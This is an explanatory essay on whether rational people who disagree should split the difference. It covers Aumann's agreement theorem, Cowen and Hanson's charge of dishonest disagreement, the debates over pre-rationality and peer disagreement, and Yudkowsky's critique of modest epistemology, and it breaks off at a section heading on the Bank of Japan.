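# The Modesty Argument: should rational people who disagree split the difference?

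## What does Aumann's theorem prove, and why do Cowen and Hanson apply it to people?

The modesty argument is the claim that people who know they disagree about a fact should each move toward the other's estimate until they agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, gave it that name in December 2006 on the blog Overcoming Bias, where he argued against it. He was responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who, together with another economist, Tyler Cowen, had argued that most disagreement is dishonest.

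The modesty argument draws on Aumann's theorem, which concerns ideal reasoners called Bayesians. A Bayesian holds probabilities and revises them by conditioning on what he learns, which means he rules out the possibilities that the new information excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. His prior is the set of probabilities he would assign before receiving any of the information in question. Two reasoners have common priors if they would hold the same probabilities given the same information.

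The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2015) gives a simple example in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*. Two friends think a person they have not met is equally likely to be a young woman, an old woman, a young man or an old man, so they give each possibility 25%. One friend then learns that the person is a woman, and the other learns that the person is old. The first now puts the probability that the person is a woman at 100%, and the second puts it at 50%. Neither has made a mistake, because they have a common prior but different information.

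If the first friend says "100%" aloud, the second will move to 100% as well. Saying it makes the opinion common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is much stronger than everyone simply knowing it, as Aaronson illustrates with two children who have muddy foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not his own, so both know that at least one forehead is muddy, but neither knows that the other knows it. A teacher announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks who can tell that his own forehead is. Neither can. When the teacher asks again, both can, because each reasons that if he were clean, the other would have said yes the first time. They could work this out only after the announcement, even though both already knew what it said.

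### The theorem and two witnesses

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and the probability each now gives to some event is common knowledge between them, then the two probabilities are equal.

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) explain the proof with an example of two witnesses. John and Mary hear a noise, look out of different windows and see a car speeding away. John first thinks it is an old tan Ford, while Mary thinks it is a newer brown Chevy. They repeatedly share their opinions and revise them, until the opinions stop changing and become common knowledge. Suppose John now estimates that the car is X years old and Mary estimates that it is Y years old.

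Collect every possible state of the world in which the two are mutually aware of exactly these estimates, and call the collection S. John knows more than that he is somewhere in S. He knows how clear his view was, for instance, and how much he knows about cars. But in every part of S his estimate is X, whatever his grounds for it. So a John who knew only that he was somewhere in S would also say X, since his estimate over the whole of S is an average of his estimates over its parts, and an average of Xs is X. A Mary who knew only that she was somewhere in S would, for the same reason, say Y. These two stripped-down witnesses have exactly the same information, and with common priors they must give the same estimate. So X = Y. (Common knowledge is what makes the averaging legitimate: it ensures that S never cuts through the middle of what either witness considers possible.)

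John and Mary may trade evidence, but they don't have to, because a trusted Bayesian's opinion already summarizes everything he knows. Aaronson explains why the exchange must end. As long as the two still differ, some announcement will rule out possibilities for the listener, and this can happen only so many times because the number of possibilities is finite. The exchange doesn't take very long, either. Cowen and Hanson cite a result of Aaronson's that after exchanging about a thousand bits, two Bayesians have less than a 10% chance of differing by more than 10%.

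### Agreement without meeting in the middle

These arguments do not show that people who disagree should split the difference, though *Modesty Argument*, an entry on the rationality discussion site LessWrong, presents them in roughly that way, with each party moving towards the other until they agree. The programmer Hal Finney, who sympathised with Hanson, answered Yudkowsky's post with a counterexample.

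Suppose two fair coins both land heads. One person learns only how the first coin fell, another learns only how the second fell, and each estimates the probability that both are heads. Each says 50%. Either would have said 0% after seeing tails, so each can infer that the other saw heads, and both move to 100%. Both changed their estimates even though they had agreed. Finney then varied the example so that they disagree at first. Both know that the first coin is biased and lands heads 60% of the time. The person who saw the first coin says 50%, the person who saw the second says 60%, and after hearing each other both say 100%. Splitting the difference at 55% would have ignored the information in each other's estimates.

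In one case from Finney's *The Coin Guessing Game*, A and B each receive a hint about a coin. Each knows the quality of his own hint, but only that the other's lies between 0 and 1. A's hint has quality 0.8 and points to heads; B's has quality 0.6 and points to tails. Each assumes that the other's hint is average, at 0.5, and sticks to his guess. Each then sees that the other has stuck too, and infers that the other's hint is between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average. A stays with heads because his 0.8 is still higher than that, but B's 0.6 is now lower, so he switches to heads. They reach agreement because B gives way entirely, persuaded by A's refusal to switch.

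The theorem supports the modesty argument's conclusion that rational people should end up agreeing, but not its method of splitting the difference. Two Bayesians will reach the same opinion, but it can fall outside the range between their original opinions or match one of them.

### The charge of dishonesty

If Mary and John are Bayesians with common priors, Mary's best guess at John's next estimate must equal her own current one. If she could foresee that his would be higher, he would be failing to use what she had just told him. Their successive opinions should therefore look like a random walk. In human arguments, by contrast, if John says the car is six years old and Mary says three, she can usually predict that his next estimate will be above three. Cowen and Hanson report that people behave this way in the laboratory as well.

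Cowen and Hanson spend much of their paper answering the objection that Aumann's assumptions are unrealistically strong. John and Mary's estimates of the car's age must coincide even if they don't know each other's exact figures, as long as they are mutually aware that John thinks the car is at least as old as Mary does. They also don't need to be certain that both are honest or that they heard each other correctly. Such doubts allow their estimates to differ, but only in proportion to the doubt, because a rational Mary's estimate is a weighted average of what she would think if something had gone wrong in the conversation and what she would think if nothing had.

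The argument does not require people to have unbiased minds either. Cowen and Hanson imagine a company full of irrational employees whose truth-seeking chief executive treats their reports as data and tries to correct for their bias. Two companies run this way would not agree to disagree, and neither would two people with a similar "rational core". Hanson had shown in 2003 that similar results hold for agents with limited computing power. He calls them Bayesian wannabes because they cannot calculate everything but want their estimates to be as close as possible to those of a full Bayesian.

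Common priors is the one assumption of Aumann's theorem that cannot be relaxed, because Bayesians with different priors can disagree forever on identical evidence. Theorists dispute whether rational people may have different priors. Some, including Aumann, say they may not, because beliefs should differ only where information does. Others treat a prior much like a taste, which nobody can get wrong. Cowen and Hanson don't try to settle this dispute and instead ask the easier question of which differences people *think* are rational.

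Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement "dishonest" when it comes mainly from disputants who systematically violate the standards of rationality that they profess and hold up for others. This sense of the word doesn't involve lying and is closer to hypocrisy, helped by self-deception. Cowen and Hanson consider the possibility that people don't mean what they say in arguments, but reject it because most people have a strong impression that they do.

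A single inborn belief would be enough to produce disagreement on any topic. People probably aren't born with a separate opinion on each topic, because they can form detailed views on far more topics than there are bits in human DNA. But suppose each person has a self-favouring prior, a starting belief, held without evidence, that he reasons better than others. Mood, framing and whatever else is on his mind will push his first view of a topic one way or another. When he meets someone whom chance has pushed the other way, the self-favouring prior keeps him from correcting for these influences.

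Such a prior is odd because John will grant that if he had been born Mary, he would have thought Mary the better reasoner. His confidence therefore rests on which of the two he happens to be, rather than on any fact about them, such as their schooling or experience.

Cowen and Hanson cite surveys as evidence that people have such priors. In one, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and in another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leaders of their field. As evidence that people disapprove of such priors, Cowen and Hanson point to complaints about the school administrator who favours his son for a prize, the judge who stays on a case in which he has an interest, and the manager who picks himself for the important presentation. They conclude that people's disagreements are dishonest by their own standards,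 because people do what they condemn in others.

The step from these complaints to a standard about priors looks like the weakest part of the argument. Someone who objects to the judge may believe only that people with a stake in a question judge it badly, which would still let a disinterested person trust his own reasoning. The surveys are good evidence that academics overrate themselves, but not that they do so without any evidence. Cowen and Hanson call their conclusion tentative, which seems right. More tellingly, they observe that academics who know and accept the theory still disagree, even with each other, so ignorance of the theorem cannot fully explain the disagreement.

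Cowen and Hanson also consider how many people are free of the fault. They call a person meta-rational if he seeks the truth, behaves as if he understood the theory and has no self-favouring prior. Two such people should stop disagreeing once they have talked long enough to recognise each other. If N people have C long conversations each, there are CN/2 conversations in all. If a fraction f of people is meta-rational and partners meet at random, there should be f²CN/2 agreeing pairs. With two billion people, one in 10,000 of them meta-rational, and 100 conversations each, that is 1,000 pairs. With two million academics, the same meta-rational fraction and 1,000 conversations each, it is ten. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pair, apart perhaps from cults and fans, and conclude that at most a tiny share of people can be meta-rational, unless meta-rational people have no way to recognise one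 another.

The calculation is stronger evidence against a large fraction of meta-rational academics than against a small one. If one academic in a hundred were meta-rational, there should be 100,000 agreeing pairs, and someone would surely have noticed. But Cowen and Hanson could easily have missed ten pairs among two million people.

Cowen and Hanson admit that they have "no general recipe for how to proceed". Nobody can agree with everyone, since other people disagree among themselves, and there are many ways to define a middle opinion. They suggest looking for signs of self-deception, such as emotional arousal, self-interest or an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments, and disagreeing only with people who show more of these signs than we do. But they recognize that self-deceivers will pick whichever signs count against their opponents. Hanson later argued that we can criticize people's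 disagreements without such a recipe. If a person assigns a 30% probability to a claim and 90% to its negation, a critic can point out that something is wrong without knowing which numbers are right.

### Where priors come from

Someone could still reject this argument by saying that his prior simply differs from his neighbour's and that this is not irrational. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, tries to answer this objection. Priors have causes, and some causes are clearly bad grounds for belief. If a person learned that experimenters had altered his brain to make him believe that fleas sing, he should not keep believing it. Hanson asks what happens when someone compares his prior with his own beliefs about how he came to have it.

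In standard models he cannot do this, because every reasoner is certain of everyone's prior and so has no probabilities for having received a different one. Hanson therefore adds an earlier, imaginary stage at which the reasoner does not yet know which priors nature will hand out. His beliefs at this stage, about the world and about how he and others come to have the priors they have, are his pre-prior, q. The pre-rationality condition is that his actual prior should be what he would get by taking the pre-prior and learning which priors nature assigned. In symbols, for any event E,

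q(E | p) = p(E)

where p on the left is the fact that nature assigned these priors, and p(E) on the right is the probability that the reasoner's own prior gives to E. The condition concerns the consistency of one person's beliefs. Hanson does not assume that different people have the same pre-prior.

His two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open and infinite or closed and finite. Suppose, for illustration, that the first astronomer's prior for an open universe is 0.7 and the second's is 0.3. By the condition, the first must hold that an open universe has probability 0.7 given the actual assignment of priors. He must also hold that it would have had probability 0.3 if the two priors had been swapped, because 0.3 would then have been his own. If the assignment had nothing to do with the size of the universe, these two probabilities would have to be equal.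 Since they differ, the first astronomer has to believe that whatever gave him his prior was sensitive to the actual size of the universe, and that the second astronomer's prior carries no information beyond what it shares with his own. The second astronomer has to believe the same about his own prior and the first astronomer's.

Genetics supports neither belief. If there is a gene for optimism, a brother and a sister each inherit it or not by chance, and the brother is no more likely to inherit it in a world where optimism is warranted. Someone who accepts this and still lets his prior depend on whether he inherited the gene violates the condition. Hanson (2018), in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, says that a person with an uncommon prior must think "my prior had special origins". He also mentions that journals rejected the paper eight times and that it had collected 17 citations in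 twelve years, so scholars have not tested it thoroughly.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, criticized pre-rationality on LessWrong by imagining a programmer who flips a coin to decide what a robot will believe about other coins. In the version that Abram Demski (2018) discusses in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, the robot will expect heads either two times in three or one time in three. It knows how it got its prior and that the programmer's coin has no bearing on any other. To be pre-rational, it would have to think heads more likely in the worlds where the programmer gave it the higher expectation of heads, which it knows to be false. It therefore fails the condition without breaking any law of probability. Wei Dai concludes that the condition assumes a rational creator. Hanson denies that, but he accepts that a person who thinks "if a madman had programmed me, I would have mad beliefs"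 is not pre-rational by his definition, which is awkward because that thought seems perfectly sane.

Wei Dai's *Reflections on Pre-Rationality* adds two further objections. The first is that if people should reason as though their priors were news to them, they should apparently treat their values the same way. Everyone would then have to want much the same things, which he considers absurd. Hanson answered that beliefs are about the world, which does not change when the believer does, whereas values are about the person and may well change with him. This is a reasonable answer, though Wei Dai doubts that beliefs and values can be separated so clearly. The second objection is that Hanson never explains how to become pre-rational. The hopeful robot, consulting its own beliefs, finds two-thirds to be the right figure whichever way the programmer's coin landed, so it sees no reason to change.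 Wei Dai tentatively suggests that the robot and the one that the other coin result would have produced, being mirror images, could each infer that the other would do as it does, and both settle on 1/2.

Demski shares Hanson's sense that something is wrong with the robot, and compares it with a machine whose memory was altered by a cosmic ray and which ought to repair itself once it learns of the damage. He reads Hanson as recommending a similar repair for people, who should shift toward the average of the species when they learn that their optimism came from a genetic lottery. But he objects that Hanson doesn't explain how that revision works, and that it is unclear why actual reasoners, who have no pre-priors, should be bound by a rule about them. Hanson replied that rationality is too hard a problem to solve all at once, and that he was adding one constraint to the list. That is a fair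 defence of the condition as theory, but it is less useful in a dispute, where two people can both accept that their priors have arbitrary origins and still have no agreed way to correct them.

### What the proof leaves unstated

Hanson's critics went after the case for common priors. In 2014 the philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, granted common priors and went after the inference from there to agreement. Aumann's proof, he points out, uses four assumptions that do not appear in the usual statement of the theorem. All four concern what is common knowledge between the parties:

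- which prior it is that they share
- that each of them updates by conditioning
- that anyone who knows something also knows that he knows it
- that each of them updates only on true propositions

Lederman weakens these assumptions one at a time and finds a counterexample for each. In his main examples, the parties share a prior, condition on what they learn, and so on, but they lack common knowledge that they do.

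One example works like a die roll. Evens learns only whether the number is in the pair 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6, so he always gives "even" a probability of 1/2. Odds learns only whether the number is low (1–3) or high (4–6). When it is low, he has the same prior as Evens, with all six numbers equally likely, and gives "even" 1/3. When it is high, he has a different prior, which favours 5, and again gives 1/3. With the first prior he would have said 2/3, and his answer would have revealed which half the number was in. So it is common knowledge that Evens says 1/2 and Odds says 1/3. If the number is 1, the two share a prior, have both conditioned correctly and know each other's opinions, yet they still disagree.

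Common knowledge that the parties share some prior does little to guarantee agreement. Lederman's Leo and Ulrich have this common knowledge, but their probabilities stay at 2/3 and 1/2 because they lack common knowledge of which prior they share. Arnheim and Diotima remain at 1/3 and 1/2 because Diotima, who has conditioned correctly, might have failed to in other circumstances. Clarisse sees a distant rectangle but cannot judge its sides to within 0.6 centimetres, so she may know something about its size without knowing that she knows it. This is enough to keep her at 1/2 while Walter, who has seen nothing, assigns 5/8.

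The simplest example, and the one Lederman finds most intuitive, involves two people called Yes and Maybe. Yes is certain of something true. Maybe is not certain of it, because he thinks Yes would be just as sure if it were false. Neither believes anything untrue, and they can keep disagreeing indefinitely.

This undercuts Cowen and Hanson's inference from persistent disagreement to differing priors. The amount of disagreement it allows depends on the size of the doubt. Odds has the deviant prior for half of the numbers on the die, so the doubt in this example is large. If Cowen and Hanson's averaging argument carries over, small doubts should allow only small differences. Most people have considerable doubts about an opponent's reasoning, but Cowen and Hanson complained that people rarely have the same doubts about their own.

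## Should equals who disagree meet in the middle?

Yudkowsky accepts Aumann's theorem, but in his post of 10 December 2006 he denied that it gives two human beings a reason to move their opinions toward each other. Ideal Bayesians end up agreeing because each is trying to be accurate, not because they are trying to agree. He compares their opinions to maps. Five accurate maps of a city will match, but someone sitting at home with the curtains drawn can also draw five matching maps, and they will be no use for getting around. People who bargain their way to a shared estimate likewise reach agreement without the process that makes agreement between Bayesians worth having.

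A different argument for compromise doesn't depend on Aumann at all, and Yudkowsky states it himself. Suppose a biologist gives natural selection a probability of 99% and a creationist gives it 1%. One common way to score them is to take the logarithm of the probability each gave to the truth, so that 0 is perfect and lower is worse. If natural selection is true, the biologist scores −0.01 and the creationist −4.61, which averages −2.31. If both move to 50%, both score −0.69. The average would improve just as much if creationism were true. (This follows from Jensen's inequality: the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms.)

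The biologist's own score, however, has fallen from −0.01 to −0.69. Yudkowsky grants that a biologist who cared about the creationist's accuracy as much as his own should sign a contract binding them both to 50%, if drugs or hypnosis could enforce it. But he would be signing out of altruism. He would have no new reason to think creationism more likely, and if he already thought it 50% likely, he wouldn't need a contract.

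A defender of modesty who wants to turn the pair's gain into advice for one person has to add that neither party can tell which of them is right, which makes the compromise a favourable gamble for each. Yudkowsky thinks this fails whenever one side really can tell. Someone who is awake has no reason to doubt it just because a dreamer can also be convinced that he is awake. Likewise, a biologist who has better evidence than a creationist has no reason to doubt it just because the creationist makes the same claim.

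Yudkowsky first turned against modesty because of a thought experiment about a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. If people who feel 99% sure are right only 70% of the time, it seems that anyone who feels 99% sure should say 70%. Should the machine also lower its estimates because humans are overconfident? On the day it came into existence, nearly everyone who had ever believed himself superintelligent would have been a psychiatric patient who thought he was God. The machine would have a detailed and accurate model of its own mind. The patient would claim to have one too, but it would be silly for the machine to conclude that it was probably a patient.

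These examples show that two people can make the same claim about themselves when only one of them is entitled to it. They are less helpful to someone who wonders which of the two he is, since the dreamer also feels sure. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no full account of this. He decides case by case when to be modest, knowing he may be biased, because always being modest seems to him much worse. He also said he would follow the modest procedure with someone he regarded as an equal, which narrows the dispute a good deal.

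### Who is obviously right?

Yudkowsky asked the defenders of modesty what procedure they recommended. Hanson answered using his example of a person who assigns a claim a 30% probability and its negation 90%. A critic might suggest rescaling these to 25% and 75%, just to show that a coherent option exists, and Hanson recommends a middle opinion for the same reason. This is much weaker than the rule Yudkowsky attacked, because it treats meeting in the middle as one acceptable way to stop disagreeing, not necessarily the best.

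Hanson's other reply is harder to answer. He grants that one side is sometimes obviously right, but asks how to identify those cases. The impression of being obviously right isn't a reliable sign, because people have it far too often when they are wrong. People should therefore claim to be obviously right less often than they are inclined to, unless they find a reason to think they make this error less than others do.

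Carl Shulman, another commenter, answered that independent signs of competence can identify such cases. A superintelligence can perform feats that the patient cannot. Shulman said that creationists, on average, know less than their opponents and score lower on intelligence tests, and that most of the exceptions grew up under strong social pressure to believe. Only opponents of creationism can easily explain this pattern. Hanson preferred to follow the rough middle of expert opinion, which also goes against creationists, though he found it hard to say who the experts are. Shulman proposed narrowing the group to people who rank higher on some sign of good judgment but are otherwise representative, and stopping when the group is so small that chance outweighs the gain in quality.

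The dispute that prompted Yudkowsky's post is the best test of this. A customer named George was trying to explain to the phone company Verizon that 0.002 dollars per kilobyte is a hundred times as much as 0.002 cents per kilobyte. He went through five levels of customer support, up to a floor manager, and nobody could see the difference. The manager pointed out that everyone George had spoken to had told him the same thing. Should that have made him doubt his arithmetic?

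Hanson suspected a selection effect. He thought that the customer is probably wrong in most disputes with Verizon, and that this one became famous because the customer was right. Shulman agreed that someone who knows only that he is in a dispute with Verizon should expect to be wrong. But George could know more. He might have test scores showing that he was unusually good at mathematics. The staff were all reading from the same screen, so agreement among five of them was little more evidence than one person's word. Conceding would also have forced the company to admit a mistake and possibly to cut many other bills by 99%.

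George was right to hold out, and he could have justified it by Hanson's standard too, because a neutral person could check each of these reasons. So the Verizon case refutes a rule of compromising with everybody, but it doesn't refute the modesty argument for people who have no such reasons. Merely feeling that you are in George's position does little to justify holding out.

### Following the majority

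Compromising with one opponent at a time has a further problem, which Finney illustrates with a joke in *Modesty in a Disagreeable World*. A rabbi tells one of two quarrelling neighbours that he is right, then tells the other the same. His wife objects that they can't both be right, and he tells her that she is right too. A modest person who knew little about a controversy would likewise adopt the view of whichever partisan he met. But a rational person can't expect a conversation to shift his opinion in a particular direction, because if he expected that, he should have shifted it already. Finney concludes that one partisan's disagreement is a poor guide when equally able people hold the opposite view.

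In *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, Finney (2007) set out the view that the average opinion of humanity should be one's default belief, and that one should depart from it only for strong reasons. His argument uses a bell curve of opinions, with the truth somewhere to the right of the average. The people who are closer to the truth than the average lie between the average and a point twice as far out as the truth. They are all in the right half of the curve, which also contains people beyond that point, so they make up fewer than half of everyone. If the average is wrong by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely opinions spread), about 34% of people do better than the average. If it is wrong by two standard deviations, just under 50% do.

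Those figures show how much the value of averaging depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Independent mistakes largely cancel, leaving the average close to the truth. But when people share a mistake, perhaps because they had the same teachers or read the same newspapers, the whole curve shifts, and almost half of them would do better to keep their own opinions. If the opinions don't form a bell curve, the people closer to the truth than the average can even be a majority. In a town where 60% of people think the Earth is 4.5 billion years old and 40% think it is 6,000 years old, the average answer is 2.7 billion, and 60% of the town is closer to the truth than the average is.

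Hanson welcomed Finney's proposal, but in *Challenges of Majoritarianism* he listed questions anyone adopting it would have to answer. Should the average include babies, the dead, or people who don't understand the question? What if it differs from the view of the obvious experts, or from the price in a betting market? Do we average what people say or what their actions imply they believe? The choice of average is also unsettled. If one person says 1% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but a geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, is about 9%. Most of these questions require judging how much each person's opinion is worth, which Finney hoped to avoid.

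Majoritarianism also seems to contradict itself, since most people reject it. Finney replied that people follow the crowd on many practical matters, including some on which their survival depends. He added that he distrusts his own opinions mainly because people tend to be overconfident, and overconfidence could hardly explain his attachment to a doctrine that tells him to distrust them. Hanson suggested that the majority might even agree that Finney should defer to them. Most people think they are better than average at finding the truth, but they could still grant that an average person would do well to adopt the average belief.

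Yudkowsky objected that Finney's grounds for overruling the majority on this question were much weaker than the grounds for overruling it on evolution. That seems right. If Finney may depart from the majority because he has spotted a bias in it, the biologist may do the same.

### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers have mostly set aside who is the better judge by considering epistemic peers, people who each thought, before the dispute, that the other was equally likely to be right about the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) points out that "equally likely to be right" can mean two things. A person might think Taylor is as likely as he is to judge correctly whether the planet is warming, yet be 95% sure that if Taylor denied it, Taylor would be wrong. Janice and Danny, by contrast, know that when their answers to maths problems differ, each has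 been right 40% of the time and both have been wrong the other 20%. The philosophers' debate is mainly about pairs like Janice and Danny, who expect to be right equally often *when they disagree*.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen describes a real dispute with his friend David Lewis in *Disagreement*, a collection edited by Feldman and Warfield (2010). Van Inwagen thinks free will is incompatible with determinism, and Lewis thought the two were compatible. They discussed it at length, and van Inwagen is certain that Lewis understood every argument he knew of. He doesn't want to call either of them irrational, so he is tempted to suppose that a quirk of his brain gives him an insight he can't put into words. But he disagrees with able philosophers about many things. Either one quirk makes him right every time, which sounds a lot like claiming to be cleverer than they are, or he has had a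 remarkable series of lucky quirks. If he and Lewis were both rational on the same evidence, then the evidence didn't determine van Inwagen's view, and he might as well have tossed a coin. He admits that he can neither answer this argument nor give up his beliefs.

In practice, then, van Inwagen takes the steadfast view, that one may sometimes keep one's belief when a peer disagrees. The equal weight view is that a peer's conclusion should count as much as one's own. Its best-known illustration comes from David Christensen. Some friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly, and two of them, both good at mental arithmetic, work out the share and get different answers. Neither can reasonably assume that the other made the mistake, so both should suspend judgment and recalculate. If one gets $43 and the other $45, giving equal weight means being equally confident in the two answers, and not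 very confident in either, rather than averaging them and believing $44.

Elga (2007) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that you should give a peer's judgment the same weight as your own. Imagine that you and a friend watch a long series of horse races, initially thinking you are equally good at seeing which horse won. Nobody tells you the results. Suppose that whenever you disagreed, you were entitled to be 70% confident that you were right. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about seventy, and you could conclude that you were the better judge. But you have learned only that you disagreed a hundred times, which is no evidence that your friend made most of the mistakes. Elga adds that the conclusion would be just as absurd even if you really had judged better. This seems to be the strongest argument in the debate, because anyone who favours his own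 view over a peer's has to explain why he may not go on to conclude that he is the better judge.

But equal weight doesn't always mean 50%. On Elga's formulation, the probability you assign to being right should equal the probability you would have assigned before thinking the question through, conditional on the circumstances of the disagreement. If you calculate your share of a modest dinner as $28 and your friend says $280, you may favour your own answer, because you would have said beforehand that an answer you found insane was probably wrong. If your friend finds $28 equally insane, and each of you has been right about half the time in past disputes of this kind, the probability is 50% again.

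Elga argues that people can meet their peers in the middle and still keep convictions about politics and philosophy, because they rarely count their opponents on such questions as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about souls, rights and when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it.

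This lets Ann keep her convictions, but only by marking Beth down for opinions that are themselves in dispute, and Beth can do the same to her. Shulman's signs of competence were mostly things both sides could check, unlike these opinions. William Baude and Ryan Doerfler make a similar argument about law, holding that legal experts with fundamentally different methods are not peers and need not give way to each other. Houghton, in *Resolving Peer Disagreement about the Law*, argues that they are mistaken. If Ann may use her side's opinions to grade Beth, the equal weight view will seldom require people to revise their views in the disputes they care about most.

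### Does the original evidence still count?

Thomas Kelly raises another objection to the equal weight view in Feldman and Warfield's collection. In his example, two peers study the same evidence. One gives a hypothesis a probability of 80% and the other gives it 20%, which is what the evidence supports. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that they should move equally far when one had read the evidence correctly. On that view, the evidence seems to play no further part once they have compared opinions.

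He then changes the case so that both peers misread the evidence. It supports 30% confidence in the hypothesis, but one says 70% and the other 90%. When they meet, they average their opinions to 80%. Neither was reasonable before the meeting, and the only thing each has learned in favour of the hypothesis is that the other made a similar mistake. Yet the equal weight view seems to imply that 80% is now the reasonable opinion for both.

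A defender could answer that averaging was a reasonable response to the news, even though the resulting opinion was unreasonable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack hears a bump in the night and jumps to the conclusion that there is an intruder. He searches upstairs, finds nobody and infers that the intruder must be downstairs. The inference is fine, but the belief is still silly. Kelly rejects a version of this answer because, in the first example, it would mean that two people with the same evidence and the same 50% could differ in how reasonable they are. That is odd, but perhaps less so when one of them reached 50% through a mistake.

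Kelly thinks that even people who have read the evidence correctly should take other people's opinions into account. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to one colleague after another, all of whom independently call it unsound. The mathematician should become less confident, even though the colleagues are wrong. On what Kelly calls the total evidence view, what one should believe depends on both the original evidence and the peers' opinions. The two people at 80% and 20% should both move, but the one who started at 80% should move further.

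This is a plausible standard for someone who already knows what the evidence supports, but it is less useful to the two peers, who both think they read the evidence correctly. Kelly says, fairly, that people who reason well usually have some awareness of doing so, but people who reason badly often think they are reasoning well too.

### Equal weight applied to itself

A modest person doesn't have to lose every argument with an opponent who never budges, as Elga explains in his chapter of Feldman and Warfield's collection. If you already know that your friend is stubborn, you learn nothing new from his second refusal to move, so you should adjust once and then stop.

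Elga concedes a more serious charge, that a rule of moving toward peers on every subject is incoherent. Suppose you accept this rule and a peer rejects it. By your own rule, you should then move away from the rule. Elga compares this to a consumer magazine whose editors recommend toaster X and also recommend following the advice of a rival magazine. Readers can't do both, because the rival's editors recommend toaster Y.

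Elga's solution is to apply the rule to everything except disagreement itself. He argues that every fundamental method needs such an exemption, although this one looks like special pleading, as Finney's exemption for majoritarianism did. The editors, for example, have to rank their own magazine first if they want their advice about toasters to be consistent. The argument works, but it gives little support to equal weight in particular, since someone whose policy is never to listen to anybody can claim the same exemption. It removes an objection, but the case for equal weight still rests on the horse-race examples. Critics have nevertheless gone as far as writing an obituary for the view that peers should move toward each other, according to Justin (2025), who defends it in *More Hope for Conciliationism*.

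### When 80% and 60% make 86%

So far the peers have mostly had the same evidence. When they have different evidence, averaging can go wrong, as it did with Finney's coins, even if they deserve equal weight. Suppose two people both start at 50% on a claim. One then finds evidence that takes him to 80%, and the other finds independent evidence that takes him to 60%. The first piece of evidence favours the claim by odds of 4 to 1, and the second by 3 to 2. Multiplying these gives 6 to 1, or about 86%. If they averaged their estimates instead, they would get 70%, and the more confident person would lower his estimate after learning of further evidence for the claim.

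Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose this multiplication as a rule of thumb for people who can't do the full Bayesian calculation. If the two probabilities are p and q, both people should move to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

They call the effect synergy when the result is higher than either starting opinion, and they object to averaging because it can never produce synergy. Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, state the opposite principle, that a resolution should never fall outside the range of the peers' views. That principle is sensible when two people have read the same report and differ over what it implies, but it is wrong when each has evidence of their own.

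Recent work also supports the multiplicative rule. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) begin with a reader who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning and then finds an equally well-informed columnist who says 80%. Splitting the difference gives 60%, whereas multiplying the odds gives about 73%. If the reader then consults someone who says 20% and splits the difference again, he ends at 40%, but he would have ended at 55% if he had consulted the same two people in the opposite order. With the multiplicative rule he ends at 40% either way. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove more generally that, when someone adjusts his other opinions to fit his revised one in a standard way, the multiplicative rule is the only standard rule for combining opinions that makes the order irrelevant.

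The rule fails badly when people have the same grounds for their opinions. Two people who know that a die is fair will both give a six a probability of 1/6, or odds of 1 to 5. Multiplying their odds gives 1 to 25, or about 4%, which is clearly wrong. The simple formula assumes that both started from even odds, so it counts their shared knowledge of the die as two separate pieces of evidence. Dividing once by the odds they both started from brings the answer back to 1/6. So two people have to find out how much of their evidence is the same before they can know which number to adopt, and they can't learn that by exchanging percentages.

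## When may an outsider overrule the experts?

Philosophers mostly discuss disagreements between equals, but in practice the dispute is often between one person and a whole profession. The equal weight view seems to imply that the outsider should give way, because the experts know more and there are many of them. In his short 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky argues that this is bad advice in a predictable range of cases. In the first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he introduces the name "modest epistemology" for the habit of distrusting one's own reasoning whenever it conflicts with experts or the majority. He recommends looking instead at what happens to people who find mistakes in a field.

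### Why some mistakes last

An amateur who thinks he has found a bargain among heavily traded shares should doubt himself. Trading firms hire people with physics PhDs, give them enormous computers and pay them by results. Anyone who finds a pricing error can make a fortune by trading on it, and the trade moves the price closer to the right one. Yudkowsky compares such a bargain to a $20 bill on the ground. A bill on a quiet street may well be real, but one that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake or glued down, because thousands of people have walked past it.

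This protection disappears where nobody can profit from correcting a mistake. In a *Book Review* (2017) on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives the example of house prices. Investors have no way to bet against a house, so if 10% of them expect a boom and 90% expect a crash, the 10% go on bidding prices up. An ordinary person can spot the bubble, but he can't make money from it or stop it. Scattered Thoughts' *notes on inadequate equilibria* (2017) describes a similar problem in schools, which could teach much more in the same time, but various incentives prevent improvement and competition.

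Yudkowsky traces such failures to three causes. Sometimes the people who make a decision gain nothing by making it well. Sometimes they can't tell who is giving them good information. And sometimes a system is broken in several places, so nobody can fix it alone.

He illustrates the last of these with a model of research. Suppose academics will take on any project that yields two citations per day of work, and funders will pay for anything that brings them enough prestige. A project that would save many lives cheaply but offers neither citations nor prestige won't happen. If only the academics were self-interested, one altruistic researcher could find a willing funder and do the work. When both groups are self-interested, an altruist in either group struggles to find a partner in the other.

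### The Bank of Japan

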